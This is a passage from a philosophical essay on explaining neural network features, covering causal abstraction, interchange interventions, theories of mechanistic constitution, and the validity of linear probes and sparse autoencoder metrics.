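| First input, with the shape units from the second | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |

The patched network answers "yes" even though it answers "no" to both original inputs, so the patch can't have worked by carrying the second run's answer across. It combined a difference between shapes with a difference between faces, as the algorithm does.

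One match proves little, but the rest are easy to check in this network. The later units depend on the shapes only through p1 + p2 and on the faces only through q1 + q2. Each sum is either 0 or 1, so four cases cover all 256 ways of choosing the two inputs.

The alignment map does not cover every state an experimenter could produce. Setting both p1 and p2 to 5 would make them equal, which ought to mean "same", but the later units would receive a sum of 10 and respond as they do to different shapes. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the map to be undefined for such states. A constructive abstraction concerns interventions that stay within what the network does on its actual inputs.

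Together, p1 and p2 meet Harding's conditions for representing whether the shapes are the same, if we take for granted what the inputs and outputs stand for. The two units carry this information, and the network uses it to answer. In the patched run, they also misrepresent two circles as different.

Misrepresentation is harder to identify when nobody has intervened. Suppose a network matches the algorithm on every input except one unusual pair of shapes, which it treats as the same although they differ. Whether the network misrepresents that pair depends on which algorithm it is compared with. A second algorithm with an exception for exactly this case would match the network perfectly, and by its standard B1 would have the correct value. The causal facts about a single network don't determine which algorithm to use. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, a researcher can speak of an error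 only if she has grounds for preferring the simpler and slightly less accurate algorithm. For instance, that algorithm might better predict what the network will do, or the larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and correct it.

### Features that no group of units holds

The same/different network has separate units for the two comparisons because its designers put them there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a smaller network how grouping can fail when the units mix their inputs. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two hidden units,

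u = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, v = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and answers "true" when u + v − 1.8 is positive. On (1, 1), u is 0.60, v is 1.28 and the total is 0.08, so the answer is "true". On (0, 1), u is −0.34, v is 0.94 and the total is −1.20, so the answer is "false".

If u represented the first input, patching u from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network still outputs "false".

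The failure comes from looking at single units. The values u and v are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives

s = 0.94·u + 0.34·v = x1, t = −0.34·u + 0.94·v = x2.

The researcher can now patch s instead, which makes s and t both 1. Converting these back into unit activations gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

A *translation* is a recoding of the variables that loses no information, so each set of old values corresponds to exactly one set of new values. Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network if, after some translation, the network's variables can be grouped to give the algorithm. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is such an abstraction of it.

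Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to a network they had trained on a version of the same/different task. They kept its weights fixed and searched for the rotation that best matched the algorithm. Their score was the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agreed. The best grouping of neurons found by exhaustive search scored 60%, and a grouping derived from the learned rotation scored 73%. The rotation itself scored 100% in the first hidden layer. A rival algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance, even with its own rotation.

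These scores are the best of three attempts, and they measure agreement on the examples used to find the rotation. A flexible search might find an algorithm that isn't there, so the researchers also ran it on untrained networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance on small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. The trained network had 16 or 32 units per layer, so its result is fairly good evidence that training had produced the two comparisons.

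Other translations are much stranger than a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one variable, D1, registers whether the shapes are the same, and another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and D1 affects nothing, like h1 in the three-unit network. But one can recode the circuit by keeping D1 as B1 and replacing D2 with a variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. This new variable always equals B2, and the recoded circuit is the same/different algorithm.

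Setting B1 to 1 then corresponds to a complicated operation on the original circuit, which fixes D1 at 1 and rewrites the rule for D2 so that it depends only on the faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle of "the shapes are the same" can't be a set of states here, and that we have to think of it in terms of this operation. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, and they acknowledge a proof that the condition becomes trivial without limits on translation.

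### Why the realiser can drop out

Even the hand-built same/different network has more than one realiser for "the shapes are different". A circle followed by a square gives p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, and a square followed by a circle gives p1 = 0 and p2 = 1. The later layers receive the same sum in both cases. A trained network might realise the same comparison along a rotated direction, and a child who solves the task presumably realises it in neurons. All of them could answer "no" because one pair matched and the other didn't. Explaining each answer by its realiser would require a new explanation for every system and would leave out what the systems have in common.

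Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made multiple realisation central to the philosophy of psychology in the 1960s and 1970s. Putnam's best-known illustration uses a rigid board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid cube slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. Its sides fit within the square hole, but its corners are too far apart for the round one, whether the cube is made of wood or steel. One could in principle derive the same result from the positions and forces of all the particles in the board and the cube. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones.

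Multiple realisation shows that a general explanation does not need the detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo further argues that extra detail can make even an explanation of a single event worse. *Causal Abstraction* recounts his example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, because this falsely suggests that it would have left a scarlet target alone. Causes should be *proportional* to their effects, including what made the difference and no more.

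The same argument applies to the network. Suppose that it is given a square, a circle and two smiles, and answers "no". It would have given the same answer with p1 at 1 and p2 at 0, so a researcher who says that it answered "no" because p1 was 0 and p2 was 1 wrongly suggests that swapping these values would have changed the answer. The proportional cause is that the shapes differed while the faces matched.

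Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect this reasoning to the mathematics of alignment by showing that any alignment can be broken down into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values of the resulting variables. Ignoring a variable is legitimate when the cause would have its effect whatever that variable did. Proportionality determines when values can be merged. In the same/different network, the researcher ignores k1 to k4, merges p1 with p2, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value, "different". If the condition on τ and ω still holds afterwards, the discarded detail made no difference to the effects of the interventions that the condition covers.

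This qualification matters because some interventions fall outside the condition. Suppose that p2 stops working and is always 0. The network will then classify a square followed by a circle as a match, but will still classify a circle followed by a square as a mismatch. One could not predict this from the algorithm, which has only one variable for the whole comparison. Yet interventionists want explanations to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and these include what would happen if p2 failed. Proportionality therefore supports leaving out the realiser when explaining why the network answered "no", but gives no general reason to leave it out when explaining how the network could go wrong.

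### Must someone show that the role is filled?

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation object that a causal role is only a description of what something must do. Williams and colleagues describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, one has to say what the parts are, what they do and how they are arranged. Millière and Buckner contrast this with merely redescribing the phenomenon. The same/different algorithm could be such a redescription, because it states the task clearly and gives every correct answer. A list of the sixteen possible inputs with their correct answers would be one too. Because the claim that the network computes B1 is about the network, someone has to show that something in it plays B1's role.

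Supporters of the causal-role view can agree, and reply that the alignment map already shows this. The map assigns p1 and p2 to B1 and specifies which of their states count as "same". Interchange interventions then test whether those two units do what B1 does in the algorithm. A network would fail this test, for example, if it gave each of the sixteen inputs its own hidden unit, active for that input alone, and attached the right answer to each unit. It would be perfectly accurate, but no grouping of its hidden units could match both B1 and B2, because for some inputs the one active unit would have to be in both groups.

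Proponents of this view think that grounding adds nothing to the explanation once a network has passed the relevant tests. The researcher already knows which units fill the role, what each of their states signifies, and what follows from changing them. Adding that the comparison holds *in virtue of* the activity of p1 and p2 would not help her predict any new experimental result. Richmond (2022) takes a similar position on cognitive science in *How Computation Explains*. He argues that computational explanations help scientists build clear models of the causal structures that interest them, and that we can understand how they do so without a metaphysics of computation.

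Defenders who reply this way concede quite a lot to the mechanist. A researcher can't complete an alignment map without saying which part of the network goes with which variable, so she has to look for a realiser to justify her explanation. The disagreement is about whether the realiser belongs in the explanation or is only part of the evidence for it. In Putnam's example, an engineer may have to examine the board's material to establish that it is rigid, but she doesn't therefore have to mention the material when she explains why the peg won't go through the round hole.

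Mechanists also do not have to insist on one level of description. Williams and colleagues deny that a network must have a single true decomposition, and they cite causal abstraction as a way to formalise the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions serve different purposes. A mechanist who agrees can accept B1 as a component of a mechanism, with p1 and p2 as components of a lower-level mechanism.

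A result from the work on rotations shows why the lower level may still be worth examining. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each example differed in one word. After a rotation, part of the model's activity matched a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100% agreement. But by searching inside that part, the researchers could split it into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, with up to 98% agreement. This part of the activity therefore represented the two words, and later layers could work out the entailment from them. In the network trained on the same/different task, a similar search inside the comparison of the first pair did no better than chance.

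The first test therefore gave the right causal role for the BERT state but a misleading description of its content. Examining the state's parts corrected the description, which supports the mechanist. But the researchers found those parts through more interchange interventions, so the correction came from a more detailed account of causal roles and doesn't show that they needed a separate kind of evidence about what constitutes the state.

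The reply is weakest for complicated translations. In the circuit with D1 and D2, an alignment exists although D1 has no effect on the output. The experimenter can make the circuit behave as if B1 had changed, but only by also rewriting the rule for D2. It is hard to see how this shows that something in the circuit already filled the role of B1, because her intervention performs much of the computation that the algorithm attributes to the circuit.

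Geiger, Harding and Icard admit that many people will have this reaction. They keep the permissive definition of implementation because it guarantees control in principle, but they don't think every true claim of implementation provides a deep explanation. A deep explanation would also require the algorithm to help predict behaviour on untested inputs, and they expect its success to depend on whether its vehicles are "native to how the system works". Causal role alone would then be enough to explain a fixed set of answers from a fixed network, but a broader explanation would again depend on how the network fills that role.

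## The view that an explanation must identify what constitutes the feature

On the constitutive view, an explanation has to specify both the feature's role and how the network fills it. In the variant of the three-unit network described earlier, two units, a and b, replace h3. Each holds x/2, and the output is a + b. The two networks normally behave alike, but the original always returns 0 if h3 is stuck at 0, while the variant returns x/2 if a is stuck at 0. A researcher who knows only that something carries x to the output can't predict which of these will happen when a unit breaks.

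### Explanation and dependence

The case for the view starts from the claim, defended by Jaegwon Kim, David-Hillel Ruben and Jonathan Schaffer, that explanations need some dependence in the world to back them. "The window broke because a ball hit it" is a good explanation because the breaking depended causally on the impact. Other explanations cite no cause, such as "The heap of sand exists because its grains do." If this explanation is good too, something other than causation must back it. Schaffer proposes grounding, which he models on causation. Grounding links more fundamental facts to less fundamental ones, much as causation links earlier events to later ones.

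Kim's description of supervenience as a "surface" relation reflects the same thought. In the variant network, the value a + b cannot change unless a or b changes, but citing this pattern does not explain why it holds. This objection is stronger against citing a probe's accuracy, which is a pattern over a sample and might fail on the next input.

The claim that a dependence relation must back every explanation doesn't favour constitution over causal role, because causal dependence is dependence too. If someone asks why the network returned 5, a causal answer is that a hidden state carried 5 to the output. What made it true that the hidden state carried 5 is a different question, which calls for a constitutive answer. Defenders of the constitutive view think that anyone who explains behaviour by a feature must answer both questions. Defenders of the causal-role view can agree that both are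 good questions but deny that every explanation must answer both.

Some philosophers also doubt that grounding in general is the right relation to look for. In a 2014 paper, Jessica Wilson argued that we don't need it once we have specific relations such as identity, realisation and the relation of part to whole. If we know only that a mental state is grounded in a brain state, we don't know whether the two are identical, or whether the mental state has effects of its own. Wilson argued that we can answer such questions by finding out which specific relation holds. Defenders of grounding reply that the specific relations don't always tell us which side explains the other. Schaffer holds that the universe as a whole is more fundamental than its parts, so knowing that one thing is part of another is not enough to tell us which explains which. Wilson answers that we can specify separately which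 things are fundamental.

Wilson's doubt matters in practice for interpretability. Saying that a model represents a statement as true "in virtue of" its activations tells us almost nothing, because everything a model does, it does in virtue of its activations and weights. An informative claim must specify how the activations relate to the representation and how to test for that relation. Philosophers of neuroscience have tried to supply both.

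### Craver's mutual manipulability

Carl Craver proposed the best-known theory of constitution in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He wanted to separate the parts of a system that belong in an explanation from those that don't. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, illustrate the problem with a moving car. The engine, transmission and turning wheels contribute to the movement. The air conditioning and ashtray are also parts of the car, but they don't contribute, even though the engine drives the air conditioning.

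Craver's test combines two experiments. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers change what a part does and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes. In a top-down experiment, they change the behaviour of the whole and see whether the part changes. The part is a constituent if both experiments produce a change, which is why Craver called his theory *mutual manipulability*. For example, when a driver takes her foot off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. When something adds friction to the car's movement, the engine works harder. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* gives an example from research on spatial memory. In top-down experiments, researchers put rats in familiar mazes and recorded activity in the hippocampus. In bottom-up experiments, others suppressed activity in the hippocampus and measured the effect on the rats' ability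 to find their way.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, discuss Craver's example of blood flow as a mere correlate. When someone performs a mental task, blood flow in her brain changes, which MRI scanners can detect. But preventing this change would not prevent her from performing the task, so Craver concludes that it is not part of the mechanism. The unit h1 is also a mere correlate, since a new input changes h1 but changing h1 directly makes no difference to the output.

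This verdict doesn't quite follow from Craver's most explicit statement of the theory, on which a part is relevant if both experiments succeed and irrelevant if both fail. Blood flow and h1 pass the top-down test but fail the bottom-up test, so neither condition covers them. Craver nevertheless excludes blood flow because it fails the bottom-up test. Baumgartner and Casini think his project requires a test that can exclude parts as well as include them, because he judges an explanation by whether it mentions all the constituents and nothing else.

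### Why no intervention on a whole can spare its parts

In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter published an objection that later theorists have had to answer. Craver had taken his concept of an intervention from James Woodward, who requires interventions to be *surgical*. If a researcher intervenes on X to find out whether X affects Y, any effect the intervention has on Y must go through X. Otherwise, something else she did might have changed Y.

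Suppose a researcher wants to intervene surgically on the variant network's feature, a + b, to see whether a changes. She raises the input from 4 to 6, which raises the feature from 4 to 6 and each unit from 2 to 3. The change in the feature can't have caused the change in a, because the two overlap and neither comes first. Her action therefore reached the feature and the unit along separate paths. Philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed*, like an attempt to press one piano key that also presses its neighbour. No other method would avoid this, since nothing changes a + b without changing a or b.

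The same holds for any whole that supervenes on its parts, so the top-down experiments that Craver's definition requires are impossible, and if the definition were right, nothing would constitute anything. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, notes that the 2016 objection left open whether surgical bottom-up interventions exist. Baumgartner and Casini later argued that these interventions don't exist either, at least between a part and its own whole. If parts don't cause wholes, an action that changes both must again do so along two paths.

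Woodward has since relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole supervenes on. This makes the experiments possible again, but Baumgartner and Casini object that the results can't show whether the part constitutes the whole. The results would be the same if the researcher's action affected the part and the whole separately, with no further relation between them. The unit h1 shows that this second model is sometimes correct, because raising the input to the original network changes both h1 and the value that h3 carries, although neither constitutes the other.

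### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues answered the objection in 2021 by redescribing the whole as a process with an input and an output. In their example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input, and the backward movement is the output. A researcher intervenes on the process by touching the worm, and she can do this surgically because the touch is not made up of the neurons that respond to it. A constituent is anything that lies causally between the input and the output.

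The evidence that they ask for consists of three experiments and a matching requirement:

- blocking the part while the input is present changes or prevents the output;
- stimulating the part produces the output;
- researchers detect activity in the part when they supply the input and observe the output;
- the activity is of the same kind in all three experiments, and its size falls within overlapping ranges.

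The three-unit network is simple enough to run all of these by hand, with 3 as the input and 3 as the output to be explained.

| Unit | Output when the unit is set to 0 and the input is 3 | Output when the unit is set directly and the input is 0 | Value of the unit when the input is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 0, whatever its value | 3 |
| h2 | 3 | 3, if h2 is set to 1.5 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 3, if h3 is set to 3 | 3 |

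Only h3 passes every test, and the value that produces the output, 3, matches the unit's value in the ordinary run. Unit h2 can produce the output, but it is inactive when the network does so normally.

Craver and colleagues offer these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for constitution, because they think some constituents fail them. For example, each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so blocking one has no effect. Another example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals. No way of stimulating the bracket will make the bicycle move, but Craver and colleagues still count it as a constituent of cycling.

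This means the theory cannot rule anything out as a constituent, so it gives no grounds for saying that h1 is a mere correlate or that explaining the output by h1 is a mistake. Baumgartner and Casini regard this as giving up the theory's original purpose. They also see a problem for debates about whether devices outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking, where Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) recommend the revised test in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*. Because the test can confirm constituents but never exclude them, it will favour the view that the mind extends into its tools.

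Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new theory turns constitution into a kind of causation. In the network, h3 depends on the input and the output depends on h3. These are ordinary causal relations between distinct things. The phenomenon itself, which is that the network returns its input unchanged, is not part of these relations. The matched experiments do not require rewiring the network, but changing the phenomenon would. For example, raising the weight between h3 and the output from 1 to 2 would make the network double its input.

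The experiments can also succeed when no influence passes through the part. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with a background condition that has three settings. In the first, the input affects the part but the part doesn't affect the output. In the other two, the part affects the output but isn't affected by the input. If researchers happen to observe the part in the first setting and to block and stimulate it in the other two, it passes every test, even though the input doesn't affect the output through it in any setting. Researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping the background fixed, blocking every other route, and checking whether the input still affects the output. Interpretability researchers run the same risk if they probe an activation on one set of prompts and patch it on another.

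### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory turns the 2016 objection into a definition. If nobody can change a whole while sparing all of its constituents, then perhaps this impossibility is what constitution consists in. They define a constituent of a phenomenon as a member of some set of variables that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: whatever the variables in the set jointly represent is, in each instance, a part of the phenomenon in space and time.
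- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon that the researchers are considering also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- Minimality: removing any member of the set would destroy the coupling.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon the researchers bring into the analysis.

Parthood excludes things that merely accompany the phenomenon from outside, and Minimality excludes idle parts grouped with working ones. No De-Coupling is the most important condition. Two unrelated effects of one cause will look inseparable until someone finds a way to produce one without the other, and this condition requires that no such way exist.

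On this theory, both kidneys in the earlier example are constituents, because each belongs to some minimal set that nobody can decouple from the regulation of the blood. The bicycle's bracket is not a constituent if it is a stable background condition, because it then has no causes in common with the bicycle's movement.

No single experiment can prove constitution on this account. Researchers have to look repeatedly for an intervention that changes the phenomenon without changing the candidate set of parts. If they find one, that set is refuted, although a part of it might still belong to a different set. If a long and varied search fails, they may infer that the set constitutes the phenomenon, because this would explain the failure. A purely causal model can reproduce all the data by positing common causes, but it doesn't explain why every cause of the phenomenon should also change one of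 these parts. Baumgartner and Casini accept that the inference to constitution rests on a judgement about explanatory power and does not follow from the data alone.

In 2020, Baumgartner and Casini joined Beate Krickel in proposing a more direct test. They looked for an intervention that changes a part and the whole at the same time, and that directly changes at most one thing at each lower level. Kistler objects that this doesn't suit mechanisms in which activities form chains or run in parallel, and that scientists rarely record several activities at once. Recording them would be easy in a neural network, but the objection about structure is more serious there, because a transformer is a long chain of layers with many attention heads running in parallel.

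### Three ways to specify one feature

To apply No De-Coupling to the three-unit network, we first have to say what the feature is. Let it be the state that carries x to the output, so that its value is the value of h3.

If the input is the only cause we consider, the set containing only h1 and the set containing only h3 both meet Coupling, because raising the input from 3 to 5 changes the feature, h1 and h3 together. But a researcher who sets h3 directly is another possible cause, and she can change the feature from 3 to 5 while h1 stays at 3, which decouples h1 from the feature. Nothing can decouple h3, because no one can change the value that h3 carries without changing h3. The set containing both units also stays coupled, but it fails Minimality because we can remove h1 and keep the coupling. So h3 constitutes the feature and h1 is a correlate, like the blood flow in Craver's example.

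The variant network shows that constitution differs from identity, though with a single unit the relation may look more like identity. In the variant, the feature is a + b, and the minimal set contains both units because a researcher can change the feature through either one while the other stays fixed. She can also raise a by 1 and lower b by 1 without changing the feature, so the feature is not identical to any particular pair of values.

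These verdicts depend on how we specified the feature. Suppose we instead define it as whatever state of the hidden layer determines the output. That state is 2·h2 + h3, which a researcher can change by setting h2 to 1 while keeping h3 the same. The minimal set then contains both h2 and h3, so the dormant unit h2 becomes a constituent of the feature even though it is 0 on every input.

Someone else might define the feature as the state that a probe reads. Since h1 and h3 both equal x, a probe trained to predict x with the smallest possible weights will read (h1 + h3)/2. A researcher can change this value through either h1 or h3 alone, so the minimal set contains both, and h1 is now a constituent.

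| Feature | Value | Input 3, no change | h1 set to 5 | h2 set to 1 | h3 set to 5 | Constituents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state that carries x to the output | h3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | h3 |
| The state that fixes the output | 2·h2 + h3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | h2, h3 |
| The state that the probe reads | (h1 + h3)/2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | h1, h3 |

All three definitions give the value x on every ordinary run, so we can't determine by observation which one describes "the" feature. We can't use the theory to decide either, because it identifies which parts constitute a phenomenon only after someone has specified that phenomenon.

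This is a serious matter for interpretability because researchers often specify a feature only by its content, such as "this statement is true", and then find it with a probe. If the probe defines the feature, No De-Coupling will pick out the units that the probe reads, whether or not they have any effect on the model's answers. To explain behaviour, researchers have to specify the feature by its causal role, meaning what it does to behaviour. The constitutive view therefore has to start from the causal-role view and add a demand to it, and can't replace it.

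The Parthood condition is also difficult to apply to a real language model. Units are easy to count, but most candidate vehicles are directions, and two directions can involve exactly the same neurons. Baumgartner and Casini use a thin notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if it occupies a region within the other's. Every direction in a layer is therefore part of the layer's activity, so Parthood excludes none of them.

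In another respect, a network suits the theory better than a brain does, because researchers can set any activation to any value and so can search for a decoupling intervention far more thoroughly than a neuroscientist can. With three units, we can complete the search by reasoning. A language model has far too many combinations to try, and where several components can do the same job, intervening on one of them may have no visible effect.

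### Constitution in work on neural networks

Philosophers who bring mechanistic explanation to interpretability use some of the vocabulary of constitution, but they rely mostly on causal evidence. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break its behaviour down into "constitutive sub-functions", assign each one to a part of the system, and then try to rebuild the system from what they have learned.

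The main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated images that strongly activate particular neurons and used them to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. They then traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input. Simple edge filters feed early line detectors. These feed detectors of lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

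The team also considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond to a limited set of curved objects and not to curves in general. They tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that changing the colour and fill made no difference to the responses. One researcher then built a curve-detecting circuit by setting the weights by hand instead of training it, and its responses were very similar to the original's. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because the explanation would probably have failed it if the explanation were wrong.

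The hand-built circuit is strong evidence that the structure Olah's team described is enough to detect curves. Whether the line detectors in earlier layers are constituents depends on the phenomenon to be explained. They send signals to the curve detectors, so they are causes of the curve detectors' activity and not parts of it. But if the phenomenon is the whole process from image to response, the line detectors lie between its input and output, and Craver and colleagues would count them as constituents.

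Olah's team found that they could read a simple algorithm off the circuit's weights, which makes the weights central to the explanation. But suppose the feature is the state of the curve detectors when they respond to a curve. A change to the weights can alter that state only by altering the activations that make it up. Those activations are enough to satisfy Coupling, so under Minimality the weights are not in the set of constituents. On the No De-Coupling theory, the weights therefore help to cause the feature but do not constitute it. If a good explanation of curve detection must cite the weights, it must do more than list the feature's constituents.

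Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to identify the causal processes behind a phenomenon, which is a weaker requirement than identifying what constitutes the feature. It is enough to rule out h1. But a causal account that cites "the state that carries x" would satisfy it in both the original network and the variant, without specifying that the state consists of one unit in the first and two in the second. Interpretability researchers who call their explanations mechanistic may therefore be committed only to the causal-role view, together with an interest in finding out where the roles are filled.

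### Whether interlevel experiments show more than causes

In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) goes further and argues that there is nothing else for experiments to find. The argument starts from a change that Craver and colleagues made in 2021, when they avoided the charge of incoherence by replacing the relation of part to whole with a sequence of causes in time. After this change, calling h3 a constituent means only that the input affects h3 and h3 affects the output. Scientists already call this *causal mediation* and can detect it without using the concept of constitution.

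Şerban tests the claim on experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals. She argues that the experiments which meet the 2021 conditions establish mediation and don't require a constitutive reading. She thinks several defences of constitution, including the idea that it has an explanatory value of its own and the appeal to levels of mechanism, fail once constitution is equated with lying causally between an input and an output. She doesn't reject mechanistic research, but attributes its strength to skilful investigation of causes at many scales, which in her view leaves nothing further for constitution to explain.

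Baumgartner and Casini could accept most of this. They had already argued in 2025 that the matched experiments make constitutive explanation a form of causal explanation. They would reply that Şerban's conclusion depends on identifying constitution with causal betweenness, which they reject. On the No De-Coupling theory, a feature's constituents are what changes whenever the feature changes. They don't mediate between the feature and anything else, and a purely causal model gives no reason why they should always change with it.

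A sceptic can reply that the feature in the variant network is defined as a + b, so it follows from arithmetic that we can't change it without changing a or b. A special relation of dependence would add nothing to this explanation.

The answer is less convincing when the feature is specified by its role. The description "the state that carries x to the output" leaves open which units do this, and researchers need experiments to find out that h3 fills the role in one network and that a and b fill it together in another. Knowing this, they can explain why no intervention separates the feature from those units. The sceptic may point out that all these experiments were causal. That is true, and Baumgartner and Casini agree that no experiment settles the matter by itself. They disagree with the sceptic about whether identifying the units adds a new explanation or only completes the causal one.

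Kistler takes a position between them. He agrees that interlevel experiments directly reveal only causal relations, but points out that these can involve variables at different levels. Researchers first build a separate causal model for each candidate part, from experiments that change or measure that part. They bring in constitution when they merge the models, using what they know about where and when each activity takes place. In the variant network, one experiment shows that a affects the output and another shows that b does. A third might show that the total, a + b, also affects the output. The researcher would not draw the total as a further step in the causal chain, because she knows that it is located in a and b and exists at the same time as they do.

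Kistler also argues that anyone who drops constitution will be left with no hierarchy of levels, only chains of causes at some most basic level. He doubts that nature has such a level, or that the notion of cause would apply there. His argument has less force for neural networks, because a network considered as a program does have a lowest level, made up of individual numbers and the operations that combine them. A researcher can record all of these for any run. The record would contain every cause of the model's answer about Canberra, but it would not show which numbers make up the model's representation of the statement as true.

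## Does a model use what a probe can read?

A complete record of a model's activations doesn't show where the model represents a statement as true, so researchers usually start with a probe. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Like the Gemini probes, it multiplies each activation in a list, h, by the matching weight in a list, w, and adds the results to get a score. The weights are fitted to the researcher's labels in training. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above a threshold and false if it is below. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new statements.

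A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 86% of the words in a text don't belong to a name, a classifier that always outputs "not a name" is right 86% of the time. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Even a score far above the baseline can mislead. The probe may have learned the task from the labels, with little help from how the model organises its activations, or it may have detected something that merely correlates with the property.

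### When the probe does the work

Suppose a network's activations identify each word but don't group words by part of speech. A powerful probe can still label "dog" a noun and "eat" a verb by memorising the right label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared. The network hadn't learned these random tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

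They tried three kinds of probe on ELMo, an early language model. Two of their results for a probe with a hidden layer show how much its size matters.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the largest can also memorise nearly all of the random tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell words apart.

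*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. In English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed a different score that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and its complexity. A property then counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

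Sparse autoencoders need a similar check. Researchers often judge them with automatic scores. A language model describes what a direction responds to, and the score measures how well the description predicts the direction's activity on other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders had similar interpretability scores and reconstructed the activations with similar accuracy.

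A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so some directions may respond to a particular word and be easy to describe. High average scores don't by themselves show that training produced the features or that the network computes anything with them. A trained network's features might still be more abstract, and Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this and routinely comparing trained networks with random ones.

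### When the probe reads a correlate

Researchers can adapt control tasks to test whether a probe relies only on a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict, from an internal state in a model's chain of thought, whether a patch with that state will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. This kept the link between position and success but broke any other link between state and label. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

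To deal with several correlates at once, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of the probe. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a list of properties. They measure its failure as *unexplained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the probe can't reproduce. They then drop one property, fit the probe again and see how much worse it does:

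contribution of A = unexplained variance without A − unexplained variance with all properties.

If the activations depended only on which word the model was processing, dropping part of speech would make no difference, even if an ordinary probe could decode part of speech very accurately.

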